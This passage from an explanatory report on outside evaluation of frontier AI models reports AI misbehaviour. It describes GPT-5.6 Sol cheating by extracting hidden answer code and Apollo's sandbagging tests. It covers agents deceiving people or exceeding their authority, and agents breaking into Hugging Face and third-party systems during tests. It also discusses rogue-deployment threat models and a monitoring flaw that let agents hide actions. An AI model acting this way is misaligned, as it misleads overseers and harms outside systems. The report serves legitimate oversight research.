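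The delay lasts longer for attackers with little money. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Small models keep improving, though, and Wallace and colleagues thought even these might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

The lag also gives everyone a warning, because tests of today's closed models roughly predict what anyone will be able to download, without safeguards, in about half a year. A government that learns in April that a closed model can attack a small company's network has until about autumn to help small companies prepare. It gets that time only if the lab or an outside evaluator reports the result promptly.

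### Releasing weights in tiers

Several groups have proposed rules that lie between publishing every model's weights and publishing none. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk, including from altered copies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights and documentation, then watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra precautions | Limit access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offer an interface while it considers publishing the weights |
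| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

A developer using this scheme has to judge the most dangerous version of its model a well-resourced attacker could make, rather than the model it trained. It should therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, whose developer can still monitor users and close accounts. That is sensible, but Tse and colleagues leave the final decision to an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and society's defences, so two developers could easily place the same model in different zones.

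The framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of its approach. In August 2026 Z.AI let selected security partners test the model, then widened access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so the example is partly a company praising its own release. But it does show that a leading open-weight developer was willing to delay publishing weights for safety testing.

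Releasing a model through an interface first can reveal flaws and common kinds of misuse. It is less useful for predicting what people will do with the weights, because the safeguards still apply to everyone who uses the interface. Only worst-case tests like those on gpt-oss address that problem before the weights are published, and the developer cannot recall the weights if the tests miss something.

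Özcan and colleagues suggest another middle tier, in which only verified researchers may download the most capable models. They compare it to UK Biobank, which gives medical data only to users it trusts. The comparison is a little too optimistic, because Meta's first LLaMA models leaked quickly despite a similar restriction. Özcan and colleagues also propose letting researchers work with a model in a closed environment without taking the files away, which should be much safer.

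The tiers are voluntary in most places. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Weights without data or risk tests

People often call these models "open source", although most developers publish little beyond the weights. Without the training data, outsiders can't rebuild the model, trace the sources of its biases or easily check whether the data included questions used to test it. These gaps partly explain the developers' mixed scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

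Some labs publish weights without saying whether they looked for serious dangers. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. Anyone could download the models and run new tests, but those tests wouldn't show what Meta knew when it decided to publish.

Disclosure can increase risk. If a developer has removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data, for example, publishing the removed documents would help someone restore that knowledge to the model. Publishing a summary of worst-case tests carries far less risk. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss but withheld the weights it had altered for those tests and the details of how it trained them.

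## What outside testers can find out

Anyone with enough skill and computing power can examine an open-weight model as closely as they like. With a closed model, the lab decides how much outsiders can see, which largely determines what they can conclude.

### Kinds of outside assessment

People use "testing" and "auditing" loosely, for work done to answer quite different questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or analyses a model or a company, from verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true. An audit includes both. Auditors compare a company's systems and practices with a standard, and check its claims against evidence the public can't see.

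| Kind of work | What the outsiders do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Attack particular safeguards | Can someone get past them? |
| Independent evaluation | Run their own tests on a model | What can the model do, and how does it behave? |
| Methodology review | Examine the lab's tests and reasoning | Does the evidence support the lab's conclusion? |
| Expert probing | Try the model on problems from their own field and rate its help | How useful would it be to someone doing this work? |
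| Audit | Check claims and practices against records and a standard | Does the company do what it says? |
| Incident investigation | Reconstruct an event from logs and other records | What went wrong, and why? |

A red team needs only one successful attack to prove that a safeguard can fail. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. A methodology review is more useful when the lab's experiments are too expensive for outsiders to repeat, as with gpt-oss.

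Expert probing relies on judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to work through their own biology scenarios using a version of the model that answered every request. The specialists rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. A specialist may notice bad advice that an automatic test would miss, but can only guess how well a novice would do with the model's help.

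Full audits barely exist. Brundage and colleagues wrote that nobody was doing frontier AI auditing, as they define it, at the end of 2025, though they counted one METR review among the first audits at their lowest level. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published that review in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, alongside Anthropic's own argument that its models posed very little risk of sabotage.

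"Audit" also has a narrower, technical meaning. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked teams who didn't know the goal to investigate the model. Exercises like this are a good way to test how well testers do, because the researchers know the right answer.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access "black-box" when testers can only send prompts and read the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and inner workings, and grey-box access adds some of these. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the lab built and uses the model. The table also includes reasoning traces (chains of thought) and model versions with fewer safeguards, because labs now often offer these to evaluators.

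| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send requests and read the answers | The model does a certain thing in the situations tested |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Repeat the tests without refusals or filters | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Reasoning traces | Read the steps behind an answer | Whether the model cheated, held back or suspected a test, if its written reasoning is a reliable guide |
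| Weights | Study the inner workings, fine-tune the model and search systematically for failures | Whether the model has hidden abilities or rare faults, with more confidence |
| Documents and staff | Examine data, records and internal results, and interview employees | How a problem arose, and whether the lab did what it claims |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any design, and lets an auditor repeat queries easily. The paper overstates the reliability of the results when it says they are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since some models behave differently when a query looks like a test.

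Black-box testers also can't examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights, because the thief wouldn't have the filter. For GPT-5, OpenAI let testers in biology and hacking use versions both with and without safeguards, which lets them see how much the safeguards contribute.

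Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5 show the value of reasoning traces. Apollo tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, if it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove an ability or block the model's release. The model scored 100 per cent on two sets of questions and 99.6 per cent on another task. But in 52 per cent of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the reasoning that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in otherwise similar samples without the incentive. Someone who saw only the answers would have found nothing to worry about, but the traces raise the possibility that the model answered honestly because it suspected a test.

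Testers with access to a model's weights can search for failures much more efficiently. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to find changes to a prompt that bring the model closer to a failure. They can also fine-tune the model to look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. A lab can allow both through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the lab's system but can't copy the weights.

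Labs have resisted some kinds of access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about code alone, because most of what a model has learned is in its weights. But that is a reason to give auditors access to more than the code, and they can use that access alongside ordinary tests.

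Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels based on auditors' access, time and effort. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, with access to several versions of the model, its reasoning traces and limited internal information. At the second, they spend at least several months, interview staff across the company, repeat some of the lab's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The third involves years of work with full access to every model, and the fourth adds continuous checks meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors.

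They recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. An audit at either of the first two levels may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception, so its readers still have to assume some good faith from the developer.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

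OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 through their ordinary developer APIs. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and compared them with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The most laborious test used one copy of Claude to play users and invent situations, and another to score the conversations. The main misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, plus 250 longer ones. The tests were meant to show what a model might do in difficult situations, rather than how often such situations arise.

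Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise). No model was "egregiously misaligned".

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but generally less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests meant to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more. A single overall score would hide this trade-off, which matters because a medical helpline might prefer refusals, while someone brainstorming shop names might not mind inventions.

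Some results reflected the testing software as much as the models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its software for Claude. The Claude models succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's in a test of covert sabotage, mostly because they were more capable in Anthropic's set-up. Errors by OpenAI's automatic grader also affected its results. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for those errors.

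Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly credible, because the company had a commercial reason to find fault with it. The comparisons between labs are less reliable, as both companies warned. The results were also dated by the time the companies published them on 27 August, because OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which neither report covered.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tries to express a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces, a technical guide and answers to questions about its internal work.

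The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and the choice greatly changed the result.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
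| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

For example, suppose a model honestly solves four of ten tasks, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and about 57 per cent if the tester drops the three it cheated on. None of these is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Dropping the tasks where a model cheated removes much of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the middle estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has such a wide range.

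METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends less on METR's own measurement than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

METR found the model's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

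An investigator inside the company would expect to find different things under each of the two explanations for good behaviour, for example in its monitoring records and training methods. A lab could therefore still pass, even though good behaviour alone is treated as suspicious. METR acknowledges that a traditional test before release can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't provide deep access to those internal systems.

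### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can disagree with a lab's reasoning without disagreeing with its conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it.

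Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. But METR's broader objection was that the results were weak evidence of the overall risk even when counted correctly.

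METR also thought the argument overlooked the important possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it, and that the faster progress could add to the danger. Showing that the model can't replace a research team doesn't rule this out.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. But it accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That evidence helps in judging the model in May, but Anthropic couldn't have used it when deciding whether to release the model in February.

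The review is probably the best example so far of what a methodology review can add. A reader of the public report could have questioned the survey's design, but would have struggled to find the miscounted answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and prepared a second review of the planned changes. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model.

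### METR's report on four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It wanted to know whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, which are whether an agent has the skills to start such a deployment, whether it has some tendency to try, and whether safeguards are weak enough for it to succeed. The evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and incidents that the companies had reported publicly or to METR in private.

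On means, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, especially when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the job, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

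METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Much of the testing that Anthropic and OpenAI had done on each other's models a year earlier was similar. Incidents in real work are better evidence of how agents behave in practice, though METR could consider only those that someone had noticed and reported.

Opportunity depended largely on monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for a time to test its internal monitoring found weaknesses. According to the report, reading the agents' reasoning was likely to work because information from the companies about their models' design showed that the most capable ones couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.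 METR could have suspected this from its tests but needed the internal information to be confident.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected agents to get much better at this within months.

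A finding about four companies covers agents they hadn't released, so in that respect it is more useful to the public than four separate model evaluations. It helps less with choosing between the companies, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. The companies could also withdraw unannounced, so METR could have learned of a problem that never reached the public report.

### The Hugging Face investigation

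In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while taking part in a hacking evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigated the breach. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the evaluation scored them than to steal the answers.

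Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed this behaviour, because it depended on so many agents communicating. The investigators didn't have to worry about whether a scenario was realistic, since the attack had happened. But they arrived after the damage and had to work from existing records. They could count messages more easily than they could establish a motive, and they could infer little from one large breach about how often smaller ones occur.

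### When tests reach real systems

Outside evaluators can cause incidents too. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two sets of tests in which its models had acted on real systems.

UK AISI had started one of the tests on 25 July. Agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a piece of hidden text. UK AISI disabled the filters on hacking to measure the models' underlying abilities, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't cover how the agents could use the open internet.

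UK AISI identified 19 occasions on which models went beyond the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. In one of its two cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it put attack code intended for the simulation on a server reachable from the public internet. OpenAI says that this set-up didn't work and that there is no evidence of any real system contacting it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the 19 actions more bluntly, as attempts to hack third parties.

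UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, after the agents had been running for up to three days. It contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August.

In the other case, the security company Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The fictional target also shared its name with a real website. A model broke into that site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and found and used login details for it. Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case the week before, according to Axios.

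The two cases call for different remedies. Irregular's model seems to have followed its instructions in an environment its testers had described incorrectly, so better isolation would have prevented the break-in. Testers can also use web addresses ending in ".test", which are reserved for testing and can't belong to a real site. UK AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it needed clear rules for what they could do there and a way to enforce them. A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations.

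Irregular paused its evaluations, added safeguards and began writing guidance on how to contain such tests. OpenAI promised to review how it and its testers identify high-risk evaluations, decide on internet access, handle login details, monitor agents and stop tests. It also planned clearer rules for reporting incidents. In August, these were still mostly plans.

Safety precautions also limit what outside testers can learn. They can't see how an agent would use the internet if it has no access, or what a thief could do with an unfiltered model if they only test it with all its filters on. Evaluators could reduce the danger by starting in a sealed environment, then allowing connections only to approved websites while a person or program watches. That wouldn't reproduce all of a real attacker's conditions, but most tests probably don't need all of them.

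### What a passed test cannot show

A model passes a test for a dangerous ability when it fails to do the dangerous thing, but it can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as poor scaffolding or a tester who stopped too soon. In UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound. It also recommends that they state whether a test measures a model's best performance, the strength of its safeguards or its standing against other models, since a result for one of these may be weak evidence about the others.

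Outside testers can also miss rare failures. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 randomly chosen requests and it handles all of them safely. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If people send the model 10 million similar requests a day, it could fail up to 30,000 times daily. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million, the tester would need about three million requests without a single failure. Even then, the tester wouldn't learn much about how the model responds to attackers, who don't choose their requests at random.

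The model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is somewhat more optimistic. He thinks it is very hard to ensure that results apply outside the settings tested, but sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of any very long-term goal.

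Time also limits what testers can find. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reports that it got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time available, so a clean result would have left out some dangers it thought worth examining.

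A correct test result can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. Auditors may examine a lab's well-behaved public model while a riskier one runs internally. Parts that are safe on their own may be dangerous together, as when a model that answers single questions carefully is given tools and hours to work unsupervised. A lab may also protect its public interface well but its stored weights badly.

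The lab may also change the system after the test. Adding a tool or loosening a filter can change what people can do with a model even if its weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds. Auditors would automatically withdraw the finding when those conditions changed, which for some favourable reports would happen within days.

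## Who controls what outside evaluators may say

An evaluator can explain the limits of a finding only if its agreement with the lab allows it to publish them. Labs and evaluators both describe this work as independent, but an evaluator can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who chooses the evaluator? A lab can pick one it expects to be lenient.
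- Who pays? An evaluator that needs the lab's money has a reason to keep it happy.
- Who sets the scope? An honest evaluator that may examine only one part of a company can miss a problem in another.
- Who can block or redact publication?
- Who can end access? An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism without anyone asking it to.

The choice of evaluators can bias what the public reads even if every evaluator is honest and nobody edits their reports. Suppose five evaluators would estimate the chance of an accident at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 per cent, an average of 5 per cent. If the lab hires only the two with the lowest estimates, the published average is 1.5 per cent.

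AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of 12 evaluation organisations, addresses most of these questions. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that labs not own them, govern them or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. It also asks labs to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for labs to hire only lenient evaluators. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed the letter.

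### What OpenAI's contracts require

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets a tester use its work for research and publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the tester produced by using them.

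A model counts as unreleased if the general public can't use it on the date the tester wants to publish. A tester that finds a serious fault in an early version therefore needs permission to warn anyone before the release, when a warning would be most useful. The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots, so a finding about an early checkpoint could stay confidential after OpenAI releases a later version of the same model. If OpenAI cancels the release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the finding may never become publishable.

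Another, more generous excerpt lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model without approval. A third makes the agreement's terms confidential too, so a tester bound by it could not have told readers how much control OpenAI had. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, but it calls them illustrative, and readers can't tell which testers signed which terms.

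OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. The payment never depends on the results, so it can't directly reward favorable findings, but an evaluator may still be influenced by wanting the contract for the next model.

### Approval in practice

METR opened its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a draft for trade secrets, but it is less clear why a safety evaluation should need approval from a communications team, which normally looks after a company's image.

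METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". It still called the exercise an excellent step forward, and wanted to try out ways of working before adding the friction of a formal relationship.

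METR's assurance is good evidence about that one post but weaker evidence about how OpenAI uses its power in general, because readers might never hear of a conclusion the company had blocked.

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they accepted redactions from OpenAI and changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after its feedback. They stood by their findings, and Reuters reports that, by their account, the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring labs from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, an influence that did not require a contract. The review went only one way, since METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the attack before publication (METR, 2026).

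The terms were stricter still when the same two nonprofits tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Yet OpenAI told Reuters in October that its standard practice allows evaluators to disclose whether it has made major redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

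### The companies' case for confidentiality

An evaluator may work for several competitors. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff can't forget what they saw at one company when they work with the other. They might accidentally reveal something, perhaps by asking why a lab hasn't tried a certain method. According to Reuters, the labs have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from being embedded at two labs at once. The second rule would protect secrets well, but qualified evaluators are scarce.

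A leak could also harm the public. The evaluators in the monitoring pilot found flaws, including one that let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. Publishing the full report before the fixes were in place would have been reckless. Bostrom's argument about narrow leads also applies if a leaked training method helps a less careful lab catch up.

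Each organisation that holds a lab's secrets gives attackers another place to steal them. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents at METR in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits access even within the organisation (METR, 2026). This is sensible, but a small nonprofit will struggle to match the defences of a company with a trillion-dollar valuation.

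Outsiders also make mistakes that a company's own engineers could catch. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

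Perhaps the strongest argument for confidentiality is that it gives evaluators more access. Labs volunteer most of what they show evaluators, and METR thinks it valuable that labs can share technical details in confidence. If evaluators could publish everything they saw, company lawyers would limit what they were shown. Evaluators who see the raw records in confidence may well serve the public better than evaluators who can publish freely but see only a press release.

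These are good reasons to remove a detail, delay publication until a flaw is fixed, or correct an error, but poor reasons to let a lab veto a conclusion. When a conclusion depends on a trade secret, as METR's confidence in the monitoring of agents' reasoning partly did, an evaluator could publish the conclusion, withhold the technical evidence, and tell readers that evidence was withheld.

### Anthropic's three tiers

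Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the reported demand for control didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and a week later it announced its terms.

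Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

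Anthropic cannot veto what METR's six embedded staff conclude about its risks, incidents and practices. It also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Accounts differ on how Anthropic treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reports that all three are off limits to METR, while UA.News and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describe them as information that Anthropic may redact. The difference matters most for architecture. If METR can see the design but can't publish it, it can still take the design into account and tell readers whether it found a problem, neither of which it could do without seeing it.

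METR may explain what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether it agrees with the removal. That should discourage redactions meant only to avoid embarrassment, since a respected evaluator's public objection would be embarrassing too. Readers would still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the redacted text.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could keep a recipe out of print without having a veto over the whole review, even though secrecy is easiest to defend in biology. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship, but SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report.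 Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review, which means SecureBio has to earn its independence by satisfying the company it is evaluating.

Accenture raises a different problem, because it sells consulting work based on Claude while its AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models and attack them to find weaknesses. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's products. Accenture will find it awkward to publish a report that discourages its own customers from adopting Claude. Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet that standard, since it is large enough that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's business. It seems to fail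 the Evaluator Forum's stricter standard, which rules out other significant business with the lab.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who know which records exist and which questions to ask. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

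The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI first told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm and that it had fired no one for raising safety concerns, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a later statement in which the company cited a "breach of trust" but gave no specifics.

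Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

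In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to bringing in evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders can't settle this, because an employer often has legitimate reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case, and the researchers gave their own side. They may have both broken a rule and been unpopular for their criticism. But the effect on evaluators is similar either way. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest response is to have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff exactly which kinds of sharing it forbids, without discussing the three cases.

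### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors for the first phase of its embedded assessments. The terms of each are different.

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

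Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to the newsletter thezvi. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees may be mistaken or speaking loosely. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which will deter employees who want to report something in confidence.

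METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and has access to checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring data. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment to examine OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

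Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access and information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which is a point in favour of Goodfire's independence. The work may be very useful, but it resembles technical consulting more than an audit.

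The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's and with the contracts OpenAI described in 2025.

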